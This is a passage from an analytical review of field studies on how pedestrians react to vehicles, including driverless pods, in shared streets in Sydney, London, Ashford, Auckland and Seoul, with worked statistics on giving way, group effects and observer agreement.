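Wang and colleagues class both as prosocial behaviour. The ball player was clearing an obstruction that he and his friends had caused, and he also had his own game and safety to think about. The woman was not in the way and gained nothing obvious by stepping in, so hers is the clearest act of help in the dataset. It happened partly because of how the driver behaved. Most motorists would have sounded the horn or called out long before two and a half minutes had passed, and nobody would then have needed to help. People do sometimes help a vehicle in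 this way, but two episodes in 304 reactions are too few to estimate how often it happens on other streets.

Wang and colleagues also cite as examples of cooperation the two people who gestured to the vehicle to go first and two interactions in which pedestrians moved onto the lawn to leave more room.

### Forty critical situations

Wang and colleagues separately list what they call critical situations, in which an unusual reaction made the encounter less safe or less efficient. These add up to 40 interactions, about 13 per cent of the total.

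In 29 of the reactions, the pedestrian was using a phone and paid no attention to the approaching vehicle. Most of these pedestrians then moved out of the way abruptly. Four smiled and one said "sorry". Two more people had not seen the vehicle because they were arranging their belongings, and one of them also changed course abruptly.

Three of these involve children. One ran out of a crowd, swerved in front of the vehicle and carried on to the other side. Another stood in its path, posing for a photograph, until the adult with the camera noticed and moved the child aside. The third, a schoolboy, was looking elsewhere as he crossed, and stopped, startled, when a man warned him.

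A man walking ahead of the vehicle turned back and was startled to find it close behind him. He had probably not heard it. Another man wandered in front of it while looking elsewhere, then apologised, smiled and moved. Three people stood on a narrow path with their backs to the vehicle. The driver rolled slowly forward and waited 30 seconds before they noticed and quickly made way.

In the remaining three interactions, the pedestrians noticed the vehicle, hesitated before crossing ahead of it, and in the end let it go first, one of them with a smile and a gesture. They are the only people on the list who seem to have been negotiating. The others had not noticed the vehicle, so they cannot have been weighing up the driver's intentions, as Monderman hoped people would, and they were not keeping out of the traffic's way, as Moody and Melia feared. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may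 pay less attention in a comfortable place with little traffic.

The figure of 29 does not show that phones make people less safe there. Wang and colleagues often saw people using phones as they walked through, but they did not count the phone users who noticed the vehicle in good time, or the people without phones who were equally absorbed in a conversation. Without those counts, we can't tell whether phone users were more likely than others to notice it late. None of the descriptions includes a collision, which is unsurprising because the vehicle moved at little more than a jogger's pace.

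### Groups and people on their own

In 25 interactions, someone in a group who had noticed the vehicle alerted a companion who had not. Groups usually moved together, for example all to the same side. People changed path in a way that separated them from their friends in only two interactions.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether groups and lone pedestrians differed in five common reactions: gazing, changing path, making way, stopping to give way and smiling. They used a chi-square test for each, which compares the observed counts with those expected if being in a group made no difference. The differences were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for three of the five reactions.

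The strongest result is for making way, and the published figures are enough to recalculate it. Wang and colleagues do not print the number of group interactions, but their expected counts imply it. The expected count for groups is 15.1 of the 40 interactions in which people made way, or 37.8 per cent. Applying that share to all 304 interactions gives 115 with groups and leaves 189 with people on their own. The table shows the observed counts, with the expected ones in brackets.

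| | Made way | Reacted in another way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In a group** | 27 (15.13) | 88 (99.87) | 115 |
| **Alone** | 13 (24.87) | 176 (164.13) | 189 |
| **Total** | 40 | 264 | 304 |

Each cell contributes the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count:

9.31 + 1.41 + 5.66 + 0.86 = 17.24

This matches the published value. In a table of this size, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and one of 17.24 or more about one time in 30,000. Groups made way in 23 per cent of their interactions and lone pedestrians in 7 per cent.

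The difference between groups and individuals in these data may have little to do with how groups treat vehicles. The code for making way applies to people who were standing, and people standing in the middle of a campus street are often talking to someone. A lone person is more likely to be walking, and Wang would have coded a walker who moved aside for the vehicle as changing path. Groups also take up more space, so they are more likely to be in the vehicle's way. To find out whether being in a group itself matters, researchers would have to compare groups and individuals who were all standing in the vehicle's path.

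The other two significant results are much weaker. People on their own stopped to let the vehicle pass in 18 interactions, compared with 13.7 expected (p = 0.049). Groups smiled in 15 interactions, compared with 10.2 expected (p = 0.047). The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if being in a group had no effect, and both values are just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

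That cut-off is meant for a single test. Five independent tests on data with no real differences have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The five Sydney tests are not fully independent, because a person whose main reaction was to stop cannot also appear under making way, but the problem is the same. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. The *p* value for making way is well below that, while those for stopping and smiling are well above it. Less strict methods give the same answer. The second-smallest *p* value is 0.047, and the limit for it is 0.0125 under Holm's method and 0.02 under the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

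The result for stopping also depends on single coding decisions. If Wang had coded one of the 18 lone pedestrians who stopped as a different reaction, *p* would have risen to about 0.066. Some of these decisions must have been close, for example when a person paused briefly and then walked round the vehicle.

The smiling result has a further problem. Wang counted a group as smiling if even one member smiled, so a group had more chances to be counted than a lone pedestrian. Lone pedestrians smiled in 6.3 per cent of their interactions. If each member of a pair were as likely to smile as a lone pedestrian, independently of the other, at least one would smile in about 12 per cent of interactions, close to the 13 per cent recorded for groups. The counting method could therefore produce nearly the whole difference, even if being in a group made nobody more likely to smile. Wang and colleagues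 nonetheless repeat the smiling result in their discussion, alongside the one for making way, as a sign that people in groups influence one another.

All these tests also assume the 304 interactions are independent. The vehicle took the same route every week among people who worked and studied there, so some of them probably appear more than once.

### One campus, one cart and no count of the rest

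Wang and colleagues think most of the pedestrians were students and staff, who may not behave like the wider population. They saw no hostility towards the vehicle, and think the peaceful setting may have made people more charitable about what it was doing there. They also argue that 14 months of footage should reduce the effect of novelty. That is plausible, but they give weekly figures only for interactions as a whole, which rose and fell with the university calendar. Weekly figures for gazing would show whether people stopped staring as they got used to the vehicle.

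The driver was visible, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may have affected how people behaved. They expect that people could want a different amount of time and distance between themselves and a fully automated vehicle. The vehicle was also small, slow and, in their view, friendly-looking. They see this partly as an advantage, because the pods and delivery robots likely to enter such places will be more like it than like a lorry. But it also makes the counts a poor guide to how people would respond to a van, let alone a bus.

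The percentages need the most caution because they are shares of reactions, not of pedestrians. "Thirty-six per cent changed path" means 36 per cent of the interactions in which somebody reacted. Wang and colleagues did not count the people who showed no reaction, so the share of all pedestrians who changed path is unknown. If, for example, 400 individuals or groups came within the vehicle's view over the 52 drives, the 108 path changes would amount to 27 per cent of them. If 3,000 did, the figure would be under 4 per cent, and most would have taken no notice of the vehicle.

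## What field counts can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues left out people who did not react. Other researchers leave out different people, or different moments of an encounter, depending on where they stand and what they choose to record. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of giving way even if people behaved the same way on both streets.

### Where the observers stand

A camera on the vehicle films pedestrians from close by and mostly from the front, so viewers can see and replay details such as a smile or a hand on a friend's arm. It doesn't film behind the vehicle, which may matter a good deal for the Sydney count of gazing. *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018) reports on a trial of driverless shuttle pods in a shared riverside lane in Greenwich, London, where two researchers watched from the side. Most people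 who looked at a pod only glanced at it, and the longer stares came after it had passed. People also took photographs after five of the passing encounters. The Sydney cameras would have missed most of these stares and photographs.

Filming can also change how pedestrians behave, since some of the people who stared at the vehicle in Sydney may have been looking at the cameras.

Observers at the roadside can follow a face that a distant camera would blur, but they also miss things. Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, placed two observers in a station car park in Leeds, one following the pedestrian and the other the driver. They still could not see the driver's head or hands in 14 of the 66 encounters. Crowds are also a problem. At a junction elsewhere in Leeds, Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a methodology for understanding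 pedestrian – vehicle interactions*, avoided the rush hour because their observers could not keep track of two particular people.

People may also behave differently if they notice someone taking notes. The Greenwich researchers dressed inconspicuously and, where possible, waited until the person had passed before writing anything down. This made them harder to spot, but they had to remember several details at once.

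A fixed camera high above a street avoids both problems, and researchers can use its film to trace whole routes. Moody and Melia mapped each pedestrian's path across Elwick Square in Ashford, so they could show that people were taking detours. An observer watching one crossing point would have seen only the people who crossed there. However, details such as a nod are hard to make out from a rooftop.

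Close analysis of a single episode keeps the order of events, which a count usually loses. One young man at Greenwich stayed in front of a pod that had come up behind him, blocked its attempt to go round, made a hostile gesture and then let it through. Recording only whether he gave way would misrepresent what he did. An analyst who replays such an episode can explain how pedestrian and vehicle reached the outcome, but not how often it happens.

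None of these methods records people who stay away. Moody and Melia also interviewed 144 people, stopping every fifth person who passed through the square. A few said they knew others who avoided it, and one, who had since come back, said, "For a long time I avoided the area." People who still avoided the square could appear only in other people's accounts.

### Which people count

Hulse, drawing on *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), treats an encounter as a situation in which two road users seem about to occupy the same place at the same time. Uttley and colleagues require only that one may need to react to the other, while Wang and colleagues required a visible reaction. The definition determines the denominator of the percentages researchers calculate.

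Suppose a van drives slowly up a quiet street past 100 people:

- Fifty are walking along the edge, well clear of the van, and take no notice of it.
- Twenty-four are walking alone in its path and stop or step aside.
- Six are also alone and hurry across in front of it, so the driver has to brake.
- Twenty, in five groups of four, stroll on up the middle without looking round until the driver steers past them.

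Twenty-four people gave way, and observers who agree on that can still report very different rates.

| Who counts as a case | Cases | Gave way | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who visibly reacts | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Anyone in the van's path, with a group as one case | 35 | 24 | 69% |
| Anyone in the van's path, counted person by person | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| Everyone on the street | 100 | 24 | 24% |

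All four figures are correct. An engineer who wants to know how likely the next person in the van's path is to move needs the 48 per cent figure. The 80 per cent figure, which follows the Sydney rule, would mislead her badly because it leaves out the 20 people the van had to avoid. A council officer asking how much vans disturb people on a street might prefer the 24 per cent figure.

Friends tend to act together, so counting four of them as four cases exaggerates the evidence, since one may have decided for all. But if they count as one case, they have the same weight as a person alone, although they take up more of the street. At Greenwich the researchers recorded one member of each group, choosing whoever differed most from the last person recorded, for instance a man after a woman. This made the sample more varied, but not random. Groups there also kept to their course more often than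 people alone, so counting every member would probably have lowered the rate of giving way.

Researchers also miss encounters when they choose in advance whom to watch. Uttley and colleagues' observers picked out a pedestrian and a vehicle that seemed likely to meet, then discarded the record if nothing happened between them. They also dropped unexpected encounters whose beginning they had missed. Someone who steps out suddenly from between parked cars is hard to select in advance, so the sample probably underrepresents unexpected encounters.

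The published figures for Elwick Square depend on similar choices. Moody and Melia tracked 281 movements but excluded 102 that stayed entirely within the area where a conventional street would have its pavement. People ran in 17 per cent of the remaining 179. If nobody ran in the excluded movements, the share of all 281 would be about 11 per cent. The figures for giving way also depend on when it is counted. When a pedestrian's path conflicted with a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way at first in 72 per cent of cases. In some of these the driver then gave way too, so the pedestrian waited for the traffic to pass in only 52 per cent of cases. Hulse and colleagues cited the first figure in 2018, and Hulse used the second in the later paper on the same Greenwich trial.

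### Categories chosen before or after watching

Categories fixed in advance, like Moody and Melia's zones, may leave out something important. Categories drawn from the footage, like the Sydney codes, make comparison difficult if nobody else has used them.

Madigan and colleagues drew up a list of descriptors from earlier research and revised it after 70 trial observations. The final list had 113 descriptors, such as "slowed down" and "turned head left". Their video coders still found that it had no entry for a pedestrian who kept the same pace while crossing, or for one who changed course to walk round the vehicle. The second omission may have mattered little at a junction where nearly everyone was crossing. But on the Sydney campus, where a change of path was the most common movement adjustment, observers using this list would have had to put much of what they saw under "other".

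A category can also be too broad. In the Leeds car park, pedestrians looked directly at the driver in 32 per cent of encounters, but looked towards the driver or the vehicle in 65 per cent. Uttley and colleagues used the broader category in their analysis because observers often could not be sure where a person's eyes were pointing.

A more serious problem is that the Greenwich checklist did not separate people who moved aside for the pod from those already walking along the edge. For passing encounters, it had one entry for people who "kept or moved" to the left, another for those who "kept or moved" to the right, and a third for those who stayed in the middle or spread across the lane. Hulse's later paper gives the same percentages but describes the people in the first two groups as having "moved over". When no pod was present, about 44 per cent of the 238 people the researchers watched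 were walking along one side, so some of the people who appeared to give way had probably not changed course.

### Whether two observers agree

If two people code the same scene separately and disagree, at least one is wrong or the definition is unclear. The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. For example, when hardly anyone smiles, two observers who mostly write "no smile" without looking will agree almost every time.

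Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the observers agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If two observers watch the same 50 pedestrians and note who smiles, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every pedestrian, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

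| | B: smiled | B: did not smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: smiled** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **A: did not smile** | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| **Total** | 6 | 44 | 50 |

They agree on 45 of the 50, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. A recorded a smile for 10 per cent of people and B for 12 per cent. By chance they would both record a smile in 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of cases and both record none in 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so *p*ₑ is 0.804. Kappa is therefore

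(0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49

The observers' 90 per cent agreement is much less impressive than it sounds, because they agreed on only three of the eight people whom either thought had smiled. If nearly half the pedestrians had smiled and the observers had still disagreed about five, kappa would have been about 0.80.

Around the start of the trial, the Greenwich researchers checked their consistency by observing the same 25 passers-by, standing close together but taking separate notes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for age and above 0.90 for everything else. Age is hard to judge at a distance, although both researchers had practised on photographs of faces and sorted more than 88 per cent of a final set of 90 correctly. If a category has two options and each applies to about half the people, a kappa above 0.90 allows at most one disagreement in 25, so the two applied their checklist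 very consistently.

Twenty-five people are too few to test agreement on rare behaviour. In the trial, the researchers saw only two attempts to communicate with a pod in 264 passing encounters, so there may well have been none among the 25. If both observers write "none" for everybody, kappa cannot be calculated, because *p*ₑ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. High agreement also does not make a category valid. Two observers could agree that a woman "kept or moved" to the right without knowing whether she had moved.

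Madigan and colleagues checked whether observers on the street and people watching film would record the same things. They chose 50 encounters at random from 123 recorded in both on-site notes and rooftop video in November and December 2017. Two coders watched the film and settled their differences, and the researchers compared the resulting codes with the on-site notes. The two sets matched on 82 per cent of all possible entries, with agreement ranging from 77 per cent for pedestrians approaching the road to 87 per cent for pedestrians crossing it. The researchers had set 70 per cent as the minimum and concluded that the method was reliable.

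That threshold is too low, because the 82 per cent is raw agreement and most entries on a long list stay blank. The video coders ticked 15.5 per cent of the possible entries and the on-site observers 19.4 per cent. At those rates they would agree by chance on 71 per cent of entries, with both ticking 3 per cent and both leaving 68 per cent blank. Kappa on these totals is about 0.39. The true value is probably lower, because some descriptors applied to almost everyone and others to nobody, which raises chance agreement. The comparison also did not test whether the two groups would have picked the same encounters, since the video coders received a picture marking the pedestrian and vehicle to watch.

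The disagreements are more useful than the overall figure. The on-site observers more often recorded where people were looking, and they tended to write "slowed down" where the video coders wrote "kept pace". Madigan and colleagues suggest that either the video coders judged speed better because they could use the timings on the film, or poor image quality hid small changes of speed from them. Without an independent measurement of speed, nobody can tell which group was right. This matters because slowing down is one of the main movement adjustments that field researchers count.

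### From posture to motive

Some researchers set out to record motives as well as movements. Kaparias and colleagues designed a method to describe the "mindset and rationale" of road users in filmed encounters in London.

The Greenwich researchers found that people slowed down more often when a pod approached from behind than when they met it head-on. In 2018 Hulse and colleagues suggested that many of these people had been startled. In the later paper Hulse suggested that they may have been slowing down to learn how the pod behaved. Both are possible, but a startled person should react within a second of noticing the pod, while someone studying it should keep looking. The checklist for passing encounters recorded only whether people changed speed, so its totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

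At Greenwich, a pod slowly followed a woman who was wearing headphones and pushing a child in a buggy. When it sounded its horn, she moved quickly aside but did not seem surprised. Hulse and colleagues left open whether she had only just heard the pod or had known it was there and expected it to wait.

Courtesy is also hard to recognise. When some of the inattentive pedestrians in Sydney smiled at the vehicle, Wang and colleagues thought they were trying to lighten the situation. But people may also smile from embarrassment or relief when they have just noticed a vehicle a few steps away. The two who said "sorry" are clearer cases because they put their meaning into words.

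Researchers can also interview pedestrians. Several people interviewed in Ashford said they deliberately kept to the edges of the square to avoid traffic, which supports Moody and Melia's reading of the detours as caution. But the researchers did not match interviews to filmed routes, so they cannot say why any particular person in the footage took a detour. Interviewing people just after they have met a vehicle would link their answers to their routes, but some might misreport their reasons, for example by saying they moved aside to be polite when they were frightened.

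## Who gives way, the pedestrian or the driver

Pedestrians at the University of Sydney encountered one slow cart on a street they mostly had to themselves. Elwick Square in Ashford had far more traffic, roughly 720 to 860 vehicles an hour between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in a 2009 council count. Researchers have also watched encounters with ordinary traffic in Auckland and on Exhibition Road in London, and have traced where people walk in the back streets of Seoul. Some found that pedestrians nearly always defer, and others that they go first about half the time, partly because the studies counted different things.

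### One set of conflicts, two percentages

Moody and Melia's two figures for Elwick Square, which they filmed in early 2011, describe the same conflicts at different moments: pedestrians gave way at first in 72 per cent and ended up waiting in 52 per cent. Out of every 100 conflicts:

| What happened | Conflicts | Who went first |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian did not give way | 28 | Pedestrian |
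| The pedestrian gave way, then the driver did too | 20 | Pedestrian |
| The pedestrian gave way and waited | 52 | Driver |

Pedestrians gave way in 72 of the 100 encounters but still went first in 48. The 72 is the better guide to what pedestrians expected, because they had to decide whether to give way before they knew what the driver would do. The 48 better reflects the outcome, which was close to even, but it may make the scheme look better for pedestrians than it was, because someone who runs in front of a car also counts as going first. People ran in 17 per cent of all crossing movements and in 24 per cent of those through the main traffic area.

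Moody and Melia do not say how many conflicts they recorded. If there were 50, the true share of pedestrians left waiting could be anywhere from about 38 to 66 per cent, given sampling error alone. The figures therefore do not show whether drivers went first more than half the time.

Both percentages also leave out what people did to avoid a conflict. Of the 179 crossing movements, 56 per cent, or about 100, went round the edge of the square, mostly by way of the informal "courtesy" crossings where each road enters it. Drivers gave way first in 37 per cent of conflicts at those crossings but in at most 28 per cent over the whole square, so they must have given way less often elsewhere. A pedestrian who detours to a courtesy crossing therefore walks further but raises the overall rate at which drivers yield in the square.

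People who stop using the street distort the figures even more. Suppose 50 people a day come into conflict with a vehicle and 36 of them, or 72 per cent, give way first. Then 20 of the most nervous, all of whom gave way, start using another street. Of the 30 who remain, 16 give way, or 53 per cent. Drivers would seem more considerate although none had changed. Hammond and Musselwhite, in *The attitudes, perceptions and concerns of pedestrians and vulnerable road users*, suggest that accident figures may fall for the same reason.

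The Ashford scheme gave drivers and pedestrians equal priority, but interviews suggest that many pedestrians who kept using the space did not feel equal. Of the 144 people interviewed, 78 per cent thought they had less priority than vehicles and only 3 per cent thought they had equal priority. Women were much more likely than men to think they had less, at 98 per cent against 63. If women also give way more often, the rate at which pedestrians give way in any street will depend partly on the mix of men and women walking there.

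### The ten British sites and the argument about them

MVA's ten-site study for the Department for Transport found the same general pattern as the Ashford film. According to Moody and Melia, pedestrians gave way to vehicles more often than the reverse at most of the sites. Drivers were less likely to give way where there were more vehicles and more likely where there were more pedestrians. Hammond and Musselwhite add that people mostly kept to the former footway, used the rest of the street mainly for crossing, and tried to apply the old rules to the new layout.

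MVA also concluded that removing kerbs and markings encourages people to move more freely and drivers to give way. TransportXtra's *No longer a question of faith* reported that MVA's Stuart Reid told a conference that, based on the study's preliminary findings, a well-designed scheme can significantly change how street users interact. Moody and Melia accept that traffic volume and speed matter to pedestrians but dispute that MVA showed the design itself had an effect. They object that engineers may have removed kerbs where traffic was already slow, and that MVA's statistical model left out other things that slow drivers, such as a narrower or deflected carriageway. Streets that scored highly for shared space may also have had these features.

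They also dispute MVA's finding that everyone in Elwick Square followed a natural route. MVA's small sample of 30 can't explain the disagreement, because if 56 per cent of people really go round the edge, the chance that none of the 30 would is negligible. Unless the square was very different on the day MVA filmed, perhaps with less traffic, the results probably differ because MVA drew its routes after watching where people went.

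Reid, who managed the study, answered an early account of these criticisms in the trade magazine *Local Transport Today* with a letter headed *DfT's shared space guidance is objective and based on sound research* (Reid, 2011). Melia (2012), in *Shared space shouldn't be the default option for street design*, replied that Moody had done the research in Ashford and that the critique of MVA and the guidance was mainly Melia's own. A reader can therefore accept Moody's counts without accepting Melia's opinion of the policy. Moody and Melia kept the criticisms in the article they sent to an engineering journal a few months later, and suggested that "policy based evidence" had influenced the guidance.

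The two studies hardly conflict on who gives way. They differ on whether removing demarcations changes this, and ten streets that vary in traffic, width, speed and layout are too few to show whether it does.

### Auckland, where the law changed too

Before-and-after studies avoid comparing one town with another. *Safety Performance Study of Shared Pedestrian and Vehicle Space in New Zealand* (Karndacharuk, Wilson and Dunn, 2014) used video and traffic counts from 2010, before Auckland converted several central streets, and from 2011 and 2012. Auckland's change in priority is the largest reported anywhere. Vehicles reportedly had priority in 91 per cent of interactions before the conversion, and pedestrians reportedly had it in 52 to 53 per cent afterwards.

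At least three things changed together. First, drivers in a New Zealand shared zone must give way to pedestrians, a rule that Royce quotes in *Pedestrianised shared spaces*. No such rule applied in Ashford. Second, the surface was new. Third, traffic was lighter and slower. On Fort Street, vehicle numbers fell by over 30 per cent and speeds by more than 25 per cent, according to Scoop's *Shared Spaces A Winner For The Public And Business*. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes on who gave way.

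The law alone did not settle who went first. Pedestrians went first in only 52 or 53 per cent of interactions, although drivers on these streets must yield to them even at busy moments. Some pedestrians may have waved drivers through, since they have a duty not to hold drivers up unduly.

The same rule covers all of Auckland's shared streets, so comparing them can help show what else affects who gives way. *Shared Space – Auckland – Operational Safety Study* (2017) reviewed five. Two carried more than 3,000 vehicles a day, and on two the 85th-percentile speed, which all but the fastest 15 per cent of vehicles stay within, was about 25 km/h. According to slides from the study, drivers yielded particularly often at the western end of Fort Street, where there were many pedestrians, traffic was slow and vehicles queued. Vehicles dominated Federal Street, where traffic was heavy and 7 per cent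 of vehicles were large. People there crossed directly, while on Darby Street they wandered across.

These contrasts fit MVA's findings on the balance between vehicles and pedestrians, and Edquist and Corben draw a similar conclusion from the limited data they reviewed. One reason to expect this is that a driver who lets one person go on a street crowded with pedestrians soon meets another, and cannot move until somebody leaves a gap. On a street full of vehicles, pedestrians likewise have to wait for a gap. The balance also affects speed. On Elliott Street in Auckland, vehicles went more slowly when there were more interactions, but slow vehicles also encourage people to step out, so the correlation does not show which came first.

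### Half the traffic and more giving way

Exhibition Road suggests that lighter traffic and more pedestrians do not always favour pedestrians. On the main part of the street, by the museums, vehicle numbers fell from 911 to 472 an hour after the rebuilding and pedestrian crossings rose from 214 to 334. Kaparias and colleagues graded encounters from five hours of video at each of three locations before the work, in August 2008, and again in late 2011. The table covers only encounters with a vehicle already moving steadily.

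| Location and year | Encounters | Approach speed | Pedestrian kept pace | Pedestrian hurried | Pedestrian gave way or turned back | Driver slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street, 2008 | 241 | 17 km/h | 43% | 22% | 35% | 14% |
| Main street, 2011 | 196 | 16 km/h | 27% | 11% | 62% | 7% |
| Cromwell Road junction, 2008 | 207 | 19 km/h | 40% | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| Cromwell Road junction, 2011 | 192 | 19 km/h | 42% | 44% | 14% | 2% |
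| Thurloe Street, 2008 | 231 | 26 km/h | 32% | 55% | 13% | 12% |

On the main street, pedestrians gave way or turned back in 35 per cent of these encounters before the rebuilding and in 62 per cent after it. Kaparias and colleagues had not expected this increase. They suggest that people will wait a few seconds for a lone car but push across when facing a line of cars, to avoid a long wait. This is plausible, although their measure of the number of vehicles near the pedestrian fell only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1, in the encounters where pedestrians gave way.

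Pedestrians gave way in a larger share of encounters after the rebuilding, mostly because encounters in which they carried on in front of a steadily moving vehicle had become rare. At the recorded flows, about 1,070 pedestrians crossed the main street in the five hours of video from 2008, before the rebuilding, and about 1,670 in the five hours from 2011, after it. If each encounter involved one person, the number who gave way or turned back hardly changed, from 79 in every 1,000 to 73, while the number who carried on fell from 147 in every 1,000 to 44.

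Kaparias and colleagues use a separate category, "effective shared space", for encounters with vehicles that are stationary or slower than the people around them. The main street had 8 such encounters in 2008 and 75 in 2011, and in 73 of the 75 the pedestrian kept the same pace. Including encounters with faster vehicles, pedestrians kept their pace in 44 per cent of encounters in 2008 and 46 per cent in 2011. If only the faster vehicles are counted, pedestrians kept their pace less often in 2011 than in 2008.

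The same distinction may explain some of Auckland's results. Vehicles often queued at the western end of Fort Street, and a queued driver loses no time by letting someone cross in front. If the rebuilt Auckland streets had more queues and slow-moving vehicles than the old ones, pedestrians would have gained priority even if drivers were no more willing to stop.

The timing of the London videos is a weakness. The "before" video was filmed during the student summer break, and the "after" video begins less than a month after the builders finished, so people may still have been getting used to the street.

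### Going first in a hurry

The Thurloe Street figures show that who goes first can be a very misleading measure of how good a street is to walk on. Before the rebuilding, one-way traffic came round a dangerous, blind 90-degree corner at about 26 km/h. Pedestrians went ahead of it in 87 per cent of encounters, but 55 per cent of people at the corner hurried to finish crossing before the vehicle arrived. On the rebuilt main street, pedestrians went first in only 38 per cent of encounters.

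Across the three London locations, people hurried more where traffic was faster. Three locations are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, since the Cromwell Road junction has traffic lights and Thurloe Street had its corner. Speed did not cause the change on the main street, where average speed stayed almost the same. Kaparias and colleagues also describe Jaredson's (2002) evaluation of Skvallertorget, a converted square in Norrköping, where most pedestrians kept their speed and direction. When neither the pedestrian nor the driver reacted, the driver was usually going slower than 20 km/h. Nobody had studied the square before its conversion, so the effects of the slow traffic and the new layout can't be separated.

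The gaps that pedestrians accept can be used to measure boldness without judging who gave way. In *Pedestrian gap acceptance behaviour in street designs with elements of shared space*, Kaparias, Hirani and colleagues (2016) measured these gaps in 25 hours of the Exhibition Road video. They define a gap as the time between two oncoming vehicles at the point where the pedestrian would cross. One common definition of the critical gap is the length that half of pedestrians accept, and estimates from different countries range from about 3 to 10 seconds. Pedestrians tended to accept shorter gaps after the street was rebuilt. Older people and those with children had been less comfortable crossing than others before the rebuilding, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

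Kaparias and colleagues read shorter gaps as a sign of confidence, but the narrower street could also explain them. The carriageway went from 16 metres wide to 8, so at an ordinary walking pace of 1.3 metres a second, crossing it takes about 6 seconds instead of 12. Someone no bolder than before can therefore safely use a much shorter gap in traffic. Parked cars took up part of the old width, so the real difference is smaller. The choice of footage could also affect the results, because Thurloe Street supplied gaps only for the "before" period. Once it became access-only, nobody there had to judge a gap in traffic. Any comparison that pools the locations therefore compares two different mixtures of streets.

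In *Pedestrian behaviour in integrated street designs*, Kaparias and Tsonev (2023) found that people on Exhibition Road walked less hastily after the rebuilding, which suggests they were more comfortable. They connect the change with the extra space and reduced crowding, but a wider footway could also produce calmer walking on a street that still had kerbs. People also became more willing to cross, sometimes on a red signal, which is legal in Britain.

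So pedestrians on the main street may have been more relaxed, used shorter gaps and still waited for the occasional moving car. These results suggest that waiting is a poor measure of fear when it lasts a few seconds and the road behind the car is empty. In Elwick Square, which had up to about 860 vehicles an hour, a pedestrian who let one car pass might soon face another.

### Seoul: patterned paving or fewer cars

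These studies mainly cover people crossing. In Seoul, where many back streets are too narrow for pavements, people also walk along the same strip as the cars. Since 2013 the city has turned some of these streets into Pedestrian Priority Streets, mostly by laying patterned surfaces. For *Perceived Safety and Pedestrian Performance in Pedestrian Priority Streets (PPSs) in Seoul*, Lee and Kim (2021) filmed three of them and one ordinary back street in 2019, and traced 273 walking paths from the same 15 minutes at each.

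| Street | Vehicles an hour | Pedestrians an hour | Width | Share of walking in the central half | Paths crossing the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern across the whole width | 64 | 629 | 6 m | 36% | 29% |
| Pattern with marked edges | 192 | 451 | 8 m | 13% | 13% |
| Pattern at the edges only | 136 | 234 | 10 m | 22% | 18% |
| Ordinary back street | 270 | 238 | 7 m | 16% | 11% |

Lee and Kim attribute the freer walking on the first street to its continuous pattern, because the other two designs suggest that pedestrians belong at the side. But that street also had far more pedestrians per vehicle, and it was the only one of the four with fewer than 90 vehicles an hour, the level below which British researchers found that adults mingle with traffic. Either factor could explain the difference without any effect from the pattern, and one street for each design is too few to separate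 these explanations.

Lee and Kim counted the middle half of the walkable width as "central", which also favours the narrowest street. A person walking 1.6 metres from the wall counts as central in a 6-metre street but as at the side in each of the others.

Parked cars affected the figures too. On the street with the continuous pattern, half of the 28 people who came by while a car was parked crossed the centre line, compared with about a fifth of the 64 who came by when none was. Lee and Kim acknowledge that parked cars force people into the middle, and that this should not count as freer walking. They did not count who gave way. People forced out by a parked car are more likely to meet a moving vehicle head-on, so parking could increase the number of such encounters.

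Fifty students wearing headsets watched 360-degree film of a car passing at 30 km/h and rated the safety of each street on a seven-point scale, with higher scores meaning safer. The continuous pattern scored 3.7, the designs with marked edges 4.9 and 5.0, and the ordinary street 2.7. Several students blamed the narrowness of the street. People evidently don't always walk most freely on the street where they would feel safest, although the ratings and the walking traces came from different people.

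### Groups that give way more, or less

Studies differ on whether friends walking together defer to vehicles more than people on their own. In Sydney, giving way while standing made up a larger share of groups' reactions than of lone pedestrians' reactions, while in Greenwich groups kept to their course more often. Kaparias and Tsonev cite earlier findings that drivers yield more readily to groups and that groups accept shorter gaps in traffic, which agree with the Greenwich result.

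Sydney's rule of counting only people who visibly react could produce such a contradiction by itself. Imagine 100 groups and 100 lone pedestrians in a vehicle's path:

| | Groups | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Walked on without reacting | 50 | 20 |
| Looked at the vehicle but did not move aside | 20 | 40 |
| Made way | 30 | 40 |
| **Made way, as a share of those who reacted** | **60%** | **50%** |
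| **Made way, as a share of everyone** | **30%** | **40%** |

In this invented example, groups give way more often by the Sydney rule and less often if everyone in the path counts, as at Greenwich. The Sydney researchers did not record how many people walked on, so nobody can check whether something like this happened there. Definitions probably do not explain everything, because the groups were also in different situations. The evidence that drivers yield to groups and that groups accept short gaps is about crossing encounters, where several people together are easier to see and harder to drive between. In a passing encounter, the same group may be blocking the way while its members talk, and they can all move aside when one of them looks back. The 66 encounters from the Leeds car park are too few to decide between these possibilities. If a third of them involved groups, the rates for groups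 and lone pedestrians would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual level.

### Measuring the time each side loses

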